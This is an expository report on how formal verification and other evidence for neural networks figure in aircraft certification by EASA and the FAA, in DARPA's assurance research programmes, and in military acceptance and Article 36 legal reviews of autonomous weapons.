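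The mapping is the developers' own assessment, and EASA has not endorsed it. It also leaves out objectives such as those on explainability and human factors. Even full compliance might not be enough at present. Christensen and colleagues note that wrong collision-avoidance advice could have catastrophic consequences, which would normally mean DAL A. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially not accept machine learning at DAL A or B.

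### What evidence could justify DAL A or B?

The committee behind ED-324 has not agreed on guidance for these levels either. Supporters of formal proof have a strong argument against relying on statistics there, because statistical evidence would require too many hours of operation, while a proof can cover an infinite set of inputs without any. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour, the usual target for catastrophic failures, would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. For major failures the target is one in 100,000 per hour, which would take 300,000 hours, and a fleet or a good simulator can provide that many.

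Supporters of process evidence reply that a proof is useful only if it covers the right property. Mislabelled training images, a missing weather condition or a wrong requirement can go undetected in formal verification, while reviews of the data and requirements may catch them. DO-178C itself relies largely on such reviews and assigns no failure rate to software. But process evidence is indirect, and a team can follow every step and still produce a network with a dangerous error. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks ED-324 concentrates on development at the expense of evaluating the finished network. Proofs evaluate the finished network, although the FAA's own list of characteristics leans more towards statistics.

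Architectural protection avoids the need for strong evidence about the network. A monitor and a backup controller, both developed to DAL A, could contain the errors of a network developed to a lower level. Conventional aircraft systems already use this design. EASA is cautious about extending it to machine learning, and Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a network's assurance level is not reduced just because the network is part of a larger system. The monitor also has to recognise danger without relying on the network, which is easier when checking altitude than when interpreting camera images.

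A review that Christensen and colleagues cite found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality, and the right mix of methods probably depends on the function. For collision avoidance, a table defines the correct answer and there are few inputs, so exhaustive checks or proofs could provide most of the evidence at DAL A or B if the authorities opened those levels to neural networks. A landing camera has no such table, so its developers would need process evidence and statistics even with a perfect verifier. For the highest levels, they would probably also need an independent source of position to detect the camera's errors.

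## Joint projects of regulators and manufacturers

EASA and the FAA formed much of their current views on neural networks in joint studies with companies that want to use them in aircraft. EASA usually conducts these studies under an Innovation Partnership Contract, in which its staff and a company examine a new technology together. The studies are research, and the regulators did not approve any products through them.

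| Project | Partners | Dates | Network's task | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDANN I | EASA, Daedalean | report in March 2020 | finding a runway in camera images | data and statistics |
| CoDANN II | EASA, Daedalean | July 2020 to May 2021 | spotting other aircraft in camera images | data, statistics and process |
| Landing guidance study | FAA, Daedalean | around 2021 | finding a runway in camera images | flight tests and process |
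| ForMuLA | EASA, Collins Aerospace | report in April 2023 | estimating how long a bearing will last | formal proofs, with statistics |
| MLEAP | Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, for EASA | May 2022 to May 2024 | speech recognition, collision avoidance, inspection | mostly data and statistics |

### ForMuLA and the remaining life of a bearing

ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance") is the only one of these projects centred on proofs. Collins supplied a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment. EASA describes its use in ground maintenance, where the estimate helps decide when to replace the bearing. If the estimate is too high, a worn bearing could stay in service, but an inspection may still reveal the mistake, which is rarely possible with collision-avoidance advice. Ladner and colleagues note that the same function could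 later inform pilots in flight.

The network is convolutional and reads a series of condition indicators over time, which are numbers that engineers derive from sensor measurements. Local robustness usually means that small changes in the input leave the output label unchanged. That definition doesn't fit here because the output is a single number, and almost any change in the input will move it a little. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) therefore states the requirements in another form. The benchmark Collins built from this work has three kinds of property.

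Robustness limits how far the estimate may move when some readings change:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for the chosen readings i ⇒ |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Here x is a recorded input from the test data. In the benchmark, between 2 and 16 readings may change by 5% to 40%, and the others keep their recorded values. If ε were 10 hours and the network predicted 200 hours for a bearing, a proof would guarantee that the estimate stays between 190 and 210 hours for every such change.

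Monotonicity requires that the estimate not get longer when an indicator of wear gets worse. The benchmark tests shifts of 5% to 20% from a recorded input. Checking monotonicity can expose a fault that robustness would miss. For example, an estimate that rose from 200 to 205 hours as vibration increased would satisfy the robustness property above but make no physical sense.

If-then properties require the output to stay within a set range whenever the inputs are within theirs. For example, a bearing whose indicators all look nearly new must have at least 150 hours left (an invented figure). These properties don't depend on a recorded input, so they come closest to what an engineer would call a requirement, but they get harder to prove as the input ranges widen.

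### What the proofs about the bearing network cover

Kirov and colleagues wanted their requirements to hold for all inputs. To use existing verifiers, they replaced each general requirement with a set of local properties, each defined around one point of the test data. They then combined abstract interpretation, which computes guaranteed bounds, with a simulation-based search for counterexamples.

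The replacement weakens the evidence more than it may seem to. When 16 of 400 readings vary, the other 384 are fixed, and a bearing on a later flight will almost certainly differ in those too. Such a set has zero volume in the 400-dimensional space, and so does a collection of a million such sets. The robustness proofs are exact at each test point, but they only sample the whole operational design domain, much as tests do. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work how large the resulting error can be.

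In 2023 the tools were also a limitation. EASA's summary of the project lists their scalability and applicability as the main challenge, especially for models with many inputs. This limitation has largely gone for networks of this size. In the 2026 competition, seven tools each decided all 62 of the benchmark's tasks, 45 with proofs and 17 with counterexamples.

The 17 counterexamples may not reveal faults in the network. A script picks the recorded inputs at random and sets the size of the changes, and a robustness property with a large δ can require the wrong output. If a vibration reading rises by 40%, the bearing may be failing, and a good network should shorten its estimate.

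Counterexamples are easier to interpret when the right answer is obvious. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that Cofer and colleagues from Collins and Boeing used Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They found that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but did not always turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

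### The objectives that ForMuLA assigned to proofs

The three qualities for which ForMuLA recommended formal methods, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, correspond to objectives LM-12, LM-13 and LM-10 in Issue 2 of the concept paper. According to Cofer, the project proposed formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance" for key objectives, with EASA's validation. An applicant can therefore propose a proof for these objectives and expect EASA to consider it. This validation isn't certification credit, because EASA did not accept any particular proof as part of an approval.

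EASA also lists the stability of the learning algorithm among the project's subjects. The algorithm is stable if slightly different training data would have produced a similar network. A verifier can't show this because it analyses only one finished network, so developers would have to train several networks and compare them. Collins used statistical methods for the quality of the data as well.

In a talk published by the software company MathWorks, Collins presents a method that covers an entire input range, but only for networks with few inputs. The method divides the range into regions and uses a verifier to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. For example, if the correct answer varies between 300 and 302 within a region and the verifier proves that the output lies between 299 and 304, the error is at most 4 anywhere in that region, including between the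 training points.

This would address objective LM-04, the limit on generalization error, much better than the statistical formula that gave a useless limit for the HCAS networks. Cutting each of the five inputs into 20 parts makes 3.2 million regions, which is feasible. The bearing network has too many inputs for this. The method also needs a formula or table with the correct answer for every input, which the bearing network lacks because nobody can calculate the true remaining life of a bearing from its readings.

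### Daedalean's camera systems

EASA ran its two earlier projects, both named CoDANN ("Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks"), with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that works on autonomous flight. The first examined how far existing guidance applies to neural networks in safety-critical avionics. Its most lasting result is the W-shaped process, which EASA has used in its guidance ever since.

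Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, down from the requirements to the code and up again through the tests. The W-shaped process adds another V before it, in which developers prepare the data, train the network and verify the trained model. They then implement that model for the aircraft and verify it again there. Developers can therefore use a proof at either verification step, and the second addresses the risk that the installed network differs from the one the verifier analysed.

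In their second project, EASA and Daedalean covered topics that the first had left out and developed learning assurance further. Both projects dealt with camera images, so the argument for the networks relied on the choice of data and on statistical estimates of performance.

Such estimates need care when the images come from video. A camera that takes 30 images per second records 9,000 in a five-minute approach, but neighbouring images are nearly identical, and haze or a low sun affects all of them. If a network tends to succeed or fail on all the images from an approach together, 100 approaches without a failure show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of approaches fail, even though they contain 900,000 images.

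The FAA separately studied Daedalean's visual landing guidance, using flight tests, and examined whether the W-shaped process could inform its future policy. This study also relied on tests and process evidence, and it did not lead the FAA to approve the system.

Some developers have argued that camera systems should do without formal proof. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* dismisses verifiers as slow and limited to small ReLU networks. It prefers methods that only run the finished system, such as adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program uses a simulator to search for the most likely ways the system could fail. The complaint about size was fair for most tools in 2023 but is no longer true in general, since verifiers have proved properties of VGG-16. The preference still makes sense for a landing camera, because a simulator can test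 the whole landing and nobody knows how to write the property that a verifier would have to prove.

### MLEAP

The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), which had a budget of about 1.46 million euros according to EASA. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a 23-person company in Montpellier that sells formal analysis of AI systems.

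They studied whether data represent the conditions of use, how to guarantee performance on new data, and how to assess robustness. Formal methods apply mainly to robustness, and EASA intended to use the results of ForMuLA in that part of the work. EASA lists three test cases: transcribing radio calls between controllers and pilots, ACAS Xu for drones, and finding damage in inspection images. Only ACAS Xu has a table of correct answers. Proving a transcription correct would require describing every way a controller might pronounce an instruction over a noisy radio, which is the same obstacle as with images of runways.

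The final report came out in 2024. According to EASA (2024), the partners identified and assessed methods and tools for these questions and proposed a development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice. EASA used the first findings in Issue 2 and planned to use the rest for its AI rules. A method that MLEAP recommends may therefore become easier to justify to EASA, but an applicant still has to show that the method works for its product.

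### A sign classifier and the case for low levels

Dmitriev and colleagues tried to show that a network can meet the existing standards at a low assurance level, DAL D. Their example network reads airport signs in camera images. Most of the objectives that a network can't meet don't apply at this level, which leaves largely requirements-based testing and control over the data and the training.

The developers later extended the argument to DAL C by running two networks of different design side by side. If each misread 2% of signs and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.04%, and the system could withhold its answer whenever they disagreed. But a dirty sign or glare on the lens can mislead both networks at once, and networks trained on similar images may make the same errors. EASA is also reluctant to accept the surrounding system as a reason to lower a network's assurance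 level. The argument is the developers' own, not an authority's decision, and it relies on architecture, testing and process rather than formal proof.

### Which networks are close to approval?

The closest publicly documented case in late 2026 appears to be Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, a DAL D network that suggests cruising altitudes. The compact network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot can ignore its suggestions. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial. Collins sent the FAA a paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results on accuracy and reliability.

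The FAA's approved issue paper records this as an agreed way to show compliance and applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The agreement settles what evidence will count. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report the approval of any product, which is a separate step.

In Europe, several manufacturers had reportedly applied under EASA's special conditions, and the first approvals were due by the end of 2025. No public record of such an approval seems to exist. In November 2025, Werner and colleagues wrote in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

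Cofer's 2023 plan helps explain why proofs have not yet been needed. He proposed two starting points. For DAL D functions, the authority could treat the network as a black box and rely mainly on tests, which is close to what the FAA agreed for the cruising-altitude network. For simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, he thought approval was possible up to DAL A if developers used formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing to justify the absence of unintended behaviour. He did not think complex networks, such as those for vision, could meet these objectives yet.

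A proof would probably be feasible for the cruising-altitude network, since the old algorithm can supply the correct answers for comparison. However, the FAA doesn't require a proof at DAL D, and EASA doesn't yet accept neural networks at DAL A, where a proof would be most valuable. Manufacturers therefore have little commercial reason to pay for formal verification of the networks that are easiest to verify.

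The FAA is studying the use of machine learning at the highest design assurance level, DAL A. In July 2026 its technical center published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, which bases its safety case on the Overarching Properties. These replace a long list of objectives with three general claims: that the developers have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves as defined, and that anything beyond the definition causes no unacceptable harm. A verifier can directly support the second claim. The document is a research report published to exchange information, and it does not approve any system for flight.

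## Defence research programmes and military acceptance rules

Some of the taxiing research described earlier had military funding. A programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, supported both the VerifAI toolkit and Collins's run-time monitor for taxiing.

### Assured Autonomy

DARPA launched the Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017, with Sandeep Neema as manager (DARPA, 2017). *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) set out three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months, running from 2018 to 2022. Neema argued that testing alone would take far too long, citing a RAND Corporation estimate that self-driving cars would need 11 billion miles of testing, taking 500 years and costing $6 billion.

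The public budget figures cover only part of the programme. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for fiscal year 2018, $17.5 million for 2019 and a request for $25.6 million for 2020, about $59 million in all.

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme aimed for "continual assurance", in which developers give a provisional assurance of safety when they design a system, then keep checking and updating that assurance in operation. The programme funded research on tools for proving or testing properties at design time, monitors that watch the system in use, and "dynamic assurance cases". An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. In the dynamic version, software re-evaluates the argument while the vehicle is running.

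Neema's plan treats evidence about a learned component as conditional. In an invented example, engineers have proved that a taxiing drone stays on the taxiway as long as the camera image is bright enough and the crosswind is below 15 knots, and monitors measure both conditions. When the image gets too dark at dusk, the software withdraws the proof from the assurance case and checks whether the remaining evidence, such as a satellite position, still supports the claim. If it doesn't, the drone slows down or stops.

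This arrangement helps only with assumptions that a sensor can check, so it only partly fixes one of the main weaknesses of proofs about networks, which is that they depend on assumptions. The taxiing proofs assume that every camera image resembles one the generator can produce, and that is much harder to monitor than crosswind.

The plan included targets, which DARPA offered as illustrations. Bidders were to propose their own.

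| | State of the art in 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that design-time tools can handle | 10 or more dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
| Computing overhead of the monitors | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
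| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

The last column was very ambitious. The quadrotor task in the 2026 competition for closed-loop verifiers has only twelve dimensions (variables that describe the system's state).

The stated goal also varied. Neema planned to guarantee safety "in adversarial environments", while the 2019 budget document refers to "uncertain environments". The difference is considerable for a weapon, because an opponent will look for conditions that a proof does not cover.

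### Tests on an airfield, off road and under water

Neema's plan used the example of an autonomous ship that would learn to recognise other vessels, obey the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, and eventually trail a vessel that was trying to escape. The research teams worked with other vehicles, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes what they achieved in the first 18 months.

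Boeing worked on taxiing with the University of California at Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT. They tested their tools in the X-Plane simulator and on a small aircraft. When an obstacle appeared, the monitoring system detected it and steered the aircraft around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the system stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. According to Assured Autonomy, the programme's site for researchers, Collins simulated a defect in a learned component in its own part of the project and showed that the monitor intervened.

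HRL Laboratories and an Army vehicle research centre used a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. The network classified laser scanner points as "ground" or "not ground" so that the vehicle could find obstacles. HRL wrote mathematical models of its learned components, proved safety properties of these models using computer-checked proofs, and added a monitor that measured how far the real system departed from the model. The monitor is a sensible addition because the proofs apply only to the models, but it can react only after the departure has begun.

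Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspects seafloor structures without a map. Vanderbilt's toolchain, ALC, covers the design, training and verification of learned components. DARPA reports that the vehicle needed much less time and energy for its test mission and did in one mission what would normally take several, but these results measure performance rather than assurance.

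DARPA describes finished proofs for only one of the three projects, HRL's. The taxiing results came mainly from monitoring and from searches for failures. The tests show that the methods can work on real vehicles, but not how reliably, because DARPA gives no numbers for how often the monitors missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Neema said that important work remained before the technology would be eligible for real-world deployment.

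The programme probably did more for network verifiers by bringing researchers together. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a later summary, lists a neural network verification competition, workshops and a public collection of tools among the programme's results.

### ANSR and CLARA

DARPA's next programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), responded to the limits of this approach. It combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. DARPA's *ANSR* gives two reasons for the change. First, verifiers and simulations have become better at finding defects in networks, but the only way to repair a defect is to retrain the network, which may not remove it. Second, a monitor with a backup keeps a vehicle safe, but a network that often triggers the backup will prevent the vehicle from completing its mission.

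The second reason is the drawback of run-time assurance already described for the F-16. ANSR proposes to address it with background knowledge. For example, if a network reports a truck in the middle of a lake, a rule that trucks drive on land can reject the report without changing the network.

Symbolic rules also make properties easier to state, because "truck" and "lake" are terms in the program. But a network still has to recognise the truck and the lake, and a proof about the rules doesn't cover that step. The runway-marking example discussed earlier has the same gap.

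DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists UCLA, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Collins and the research institute SRI among the teams developing algorithms. Some of these teams were also to develop methods for producing evidence of correctness. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory was to test the results. The programme was to begin in computer games and end with a fully autonomous reconnaissance mission in a live exercise at military facilities.

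Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) cites Pentagon budget documents for ANSR's funding, which was $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and an estimated $4 million for 2026. The total is about $47 million, somewhat less than Assured Autonomy's funding over its first three years. The analyst attributes the 2026 drop to a budget reorganisation and probably to the programme's approaching end.

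Some of the money went to the verifiers compared earlier. In their report on the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues acknowledge an ANSR contract, three awards from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and support from the Information Directorate of the Air Force Research Laboratory. The companies Safe Intelligence and MathWorks paid the computing costs. The report includes the usual disclaimer that its conclusions need not reflect the views of the Air Force or DARPA. A high rank in the competition therefore does not indicate military approval.

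A newer DARPA programme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), also combines learning with automated reasoning. In *CLARA*, DARPA criticises the common practice of adding a reasoning component to an existing large language model as a weak form of assurance. DARPA (2026) expected the programme to start on June 22, 2026.

DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) quotes a definition of "assurance" that requires results people can check and understand, based on "automated logical proofs" and approved building blocks. A neural network verifier proves properties of a network's outputs, whereas a proof of this kind may show only that a conclusion follows from the rules.

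### How much left the laboratory

The Pentagon's budget divides research by maturity. Category 6.1 is basic research, 6.2 is applied research, and later categories cover prototypes and development. A "programme of record" is an acquisition that a military service has committed to and funds. The 2019 budget document places Assured Autonomy under applied research. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, describes the newer programme as exploratory 6.1 work, one step further from procurement. CLARA involves a different design, so its earlier category doesn't mean the field has gone backwards, but it does show that DARPA still regards high assurance for learning systems as an open research problem.

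The people who would use the tools have shown signs of interest. In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office published a project page, DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), which repeats the programme's aims. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* mentions a planned release of the tools through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main office for AI. Neither document names a weapon or aircraft programme that adopted a verifier, and neither do DARPA's own pages on Assured Autonomy and ANSR. The tools may be in use anyway, because a contractor can download public software without telling DARPA, and any transition would more likely appear in the budget of the service that paid for it.

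### Who approves a military aircraft

The US military services approve their own aircraft. Their engineers start from MIL-HDBK-516C, a 2014 handbook of airworthiness criteria, and select the criteria that fit the aircraft. The handbook pairs each criterion with a standard and a method for showing compliance. One chapter covers computers and software.

The handbook is three years older than Reluplex, so it can't have been written with neural network verifiers in mind. A developer with a proof would have to persuade the airworthiness authority that the proof satisfies a criterion meant for conventional software, and would face much the same difficulties as under DO-333.

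In the United Kingdom, the Military Aviation Authority sets the rules, and approval depends heavily on a safety case, the British equivalent of DARPA's assurance case. In 1991 the Ministry of Defence's interim standard 00-55 made formal methods mandatory for safety-critical software in defence equipment. Later standards moved away from prescribing methods and left developers to choose and defend their evidence. A developer can include a proof about a network in such a safety case without a special rule, but must justify every step from the proof to the claim that the aircraft is safe.

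The FAA agreed to an approach based on test results for the cruising-altitude network, and military authorities can accept a risk that a civil regulator would refuse, such as when a drone flies only over an empty test range. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that networks which compress tables cannot be certified for aircraft unless engineers can verify them exhaustively. This is a reasonable engineering view for collision avoidance, but it is too strong as a general account of the rules.

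### Test policy and rules for autonomous weapons

Airworthiness concerns whether an aircraft can fly safely. Whether a weapon does its job is a separate decision, which in the United States rests mainly on tests. According to a presentation in a collection from ARLIS (2021), a University of Maryland research laboratory, the Pentagon's operational test office advised on requirements to make sure they were testable and relevant to the mission, approved test plans, and reported to Congress on how the system performed.

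A verifier could help most with the first of these duties, because writing a property for it requires stating the requirement in numbers. It could also find counterexamples before an expensive flight test, and the test would then show whether they matter in practice. It can't replace the operational test, in which soldiers or pilots use the system in realistic conditions. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a separate manual, 5000.101, for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

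The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, calls for rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and for realistic testing. "Verification" here means checking that a system meets its requirements by any suitable method, which would include a proof, a review or a test. The directive also provides for new testing when machine learning changes how a system operates. Proofs must be redone too, because a proof about a network no longer applies once its weights have changed.

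The British counterpart for AI in general is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It assigns responsibilities, including for verification and validation, throughout an AI system's life. Like the American directive, it doesn't make mathematical proof a general condition for approval.

This flexibility keeps camera-based systems eligible, nearly all of which would be excluded by a rule that required proofs. But it also lets two programmes both report "rigorous verification" when one has proved a property for every input in a stated range and the other has run a few thousand simulations. A buyer who wants such a proof has to name the property and the input set in the contract.

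### Flight tests and unpublished safety cases

Machine-learning programs controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, in flights in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 flights included mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over at any time.

With such protection, a flight test doesn't need a proof about the network. A proof would also have been hard to keep up to date. DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and every retrained network would have needed a new run of the verifier. Each run could take minutes for a small network with a few measured inputs. For a dogfight, stating the property to be proved would be harder than running the verifier, because there is no table of correct manoeuvres.

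The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, jets meant to fly alongside fighters, have no pilot on board to take over. Their first prototypes flew in 2025. Run-time assurance could replace the safety pilot. The network would then need a proof only for decisions that simple checks cannot verify, such as which object is the target.

Outsiders usually can't find out which evidence a military authority accepted. Safety cases contain details of performance and weaknesses that would help an opponent, and contractors regard much of the rest as trade secrets. Even the study by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, which deals with a simplified model and prototype networks, has a case number showing that it was approved for public release. The lack of a published proof for a particular aircraft is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, though a company would have a good commercial reason to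 mention a proof that an authority had accepted.

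## Proofs as evidence in legal reviews of weapons

A weapon can be airworthy and effective but still illegal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether using any new weapon, means or method of warfare would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds them. This duty to review begins when a state first studies a weapon and continues through development, purchase and entry into service.

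More than 170 states have joined the treaty, according to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, but a 2019 article he cites put the number known to carry out reviews at fewer than 20. The United States and Israel have not joined, yet both review new weapons. The US does so as a matter of Pentagon policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty too. (*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reports the opposite about the American view, but Buchan quotes a US statement.)

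Article 36 doesn't prescribe who carries out the review or how. The reviewer can be a standing committee, a single official or a commander with a legal adviser. In guidance published in 2006, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) tells reviewers to assess a weapon together with its expected use. They don't have to consider every possible misuse. A review can end in approval, refusal or approval with restrictions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it only for use at low speed in good weather, which amounts to giving it an operational design domain.

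Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use formal verification of a neural network in a weapon's legal review, or an account of a review that did. Buchan's list of the evidence that reviewers must be able to understand includes test results, computer modelling, laboratory studies and technical specifications, but not proofs, though no rule excludes them. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, noted that these reviews had no standard methods. States tend to keep their reviews secret, so a review may have relied on a proof without outsiders knowing.

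### The argument for counting proofs

One could argue that a proof is relevant to whether a weapon is lawful, because a reviewer has to foresee how the weapon will behave, and a proof establishes how a network behaves for every input in a stated set.

The first premise has wide support. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concerns weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC argues that such a weapon must be "understandable, predictable and explainable" for a reviewer to judge it. A 2022 text of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe also requires that users be able to foresee what the weapon will do.

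A proof makes a network more predictable but doesn't show why it behaves as it does, so it would meet only part of the ICRC's standard. Buchan warns that a weapon may have an excellent test record in telling combatants from civilians, but if nobody can explain the record, it may be due more to luck than to judgement. A proof rules out luck for the inputs it covers, because the network can't violate the proven property on any of them.

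The second premise is true of the network but not necessarily of the weapon, and reviewers have to examine the whole system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that a review of a missile must include its targeting sensor. A proof about the network is relevant to a weapon's review only if the other conditions for a useful proof also hold.

The ICRC's account of the user's duties gives the argument more force. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess in advance every strike that could occur, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This has the same logical form as a property, since both concern every case in a set. But the ICRC's remedy is not proof. It wants strict limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes, so that a person can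 think through the cases that remain. (It acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law already imposes.)

### Which rules engineers can write as properties

The limits that the ICRC recommends are much easier to formalise than the legal judgements they are meant to support.

| Requirement | Can engineers state it as a property? | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes only inside a set area | yes, as limits on position | whether the navigation system is right |
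| No strikes after a set time | yes, as a limit on the clock | whether the situation has changed before then |
| No release without an authorization signal | yes | whether the signal is genuine and its sender well informed |
| Attacks only on lawful targets (distinction) | only through a substitute, such as the label "tank" | whether the label is right and the target lawful |
| No excessive harm to civilians (proportionality) | no | the whole judgement |

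Engineers can enforce the first three limits with a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the weapon's release mechanism:

release = attack AND authorized AND inside the area AND before the time limit

Here "attack" is the network's output, and the other three conditions come from outside the network. If any of those three is false, "release" is false whatever the network computes. The proof takes one line and, as with run-time assurance, needs no neural network verifier. The evidence most useful to a reviewer may therefore come from conventional software verification.

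Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature, but others become lawful targets only through their use. The ICRC's example is a civilian vehicle that an army takes over to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only while it is doing so. An image of the vehicle with soldiers inside could be identical, pixel for pixel, to one with a family inside. A network that receives only the image must give the same answer in both cases, so at least one answer would be wrong, and no proof about the pixels can resolve this.

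Attacks on people raise the same problem. A soldier who lays down a weapon to surrender may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder it. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

A classifier also does only part of target selection. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes a process with several stages, in which operational, legal and other criteria gradually narrow a pool of candidates. A proof about the classifier would cover at most the stages that the classifier performs.

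Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone could write this as

expected harm ≤ k · military advantage

but there is no agreed unit for military advantage and no agreed value for k. The advantage of destroying the same radar also changes with the course of the battle. A verifier could check the inequality once someone had supplied all the numbers, but choosing them is the legal judgement.

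The law also requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. In the ICRC's view, a technical feature such as automatic deactivation doesn't fulfil this duty by itself. A proof that the feature works wouldn't change that, although it would help a commander choose between two weapons.

### A loitering munition with one proof

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a state reviews one that is permitted to attack tanks only within a circle 5 kilometres in radius. (All the figures are invented.) Its developers have proved that it keeps to the geographic limit, but they have proved nothing about the network that recognises tanks.

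The release code permits a dive only if the target is at least 400 metres inside the circle's boundary. This margin allows 50 metres for navigation errors, 300 metres for a tank that drives at 20 metres per second during a 15-second dive, and 50 metres for misses and blast. As long as these figures hold, no strike can cause damage outside the circle.

This proof supports a finding that the weapon complies with the ban on weapons whose effects the user can't limit as required, because it shows that the weapon's direct effects stay within a known area. The commander can use the proof to decide which area to check for civilians, but it doesn't show that any strike within that area is lawful. If an opponent sends false satellite signals, the navigation error could exceed 50 metres and the proof would no longer apply. The reviewer could ask for a second source of position, or restrict use where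 such interference is likely.

The reviewer has only test results for the classifier. If it mistook none of 3,000 civilian vehicles for a tank, its error rate on similar vehicles is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If 200 civilian vehicles come into view during one flight, the chance that the classifier mistakes at least one for a tank could still be as high as 18%, assuming that its errors are independent. Robustness certificates wouldn't rule out such errors, because a classifier can give the same wrong label to an image and to every slightly altered version of it.

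Reviewers can't conclude from the proof and test results that the munition reliably distinguishes tanks from civilian vehicles wherever it flies. They could approve it for a stretch of desert from which the army has excluded civilians, since the proved limit keeps its strikes inside that area, and they could also require a person to confirm each target. Reviewers still have to decide which restriction is enough. For a town full of traffic, the same proof and test results would be a good reason to refuse approval.

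### When retraining requires another review

The ICRC says a weapon needs a new review if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons takes a similar position. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft dated December 18, 2025, would have states review changes that have a "significant impact" on target identification, selection and engagement or on the weapon's expected effects.

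How much a weapon must change before it needs another legal review remains disputed. Buchan thinks only a material change makes a weapon "new", so a lighter drone with the same functions needs no second review. Australia intends to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including time in service. British guidance from 2016 requires further review after any change in a system's use or capability. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses cyber weapons, which also evolve, as a guide to when AI tools that learn should be reviewed.

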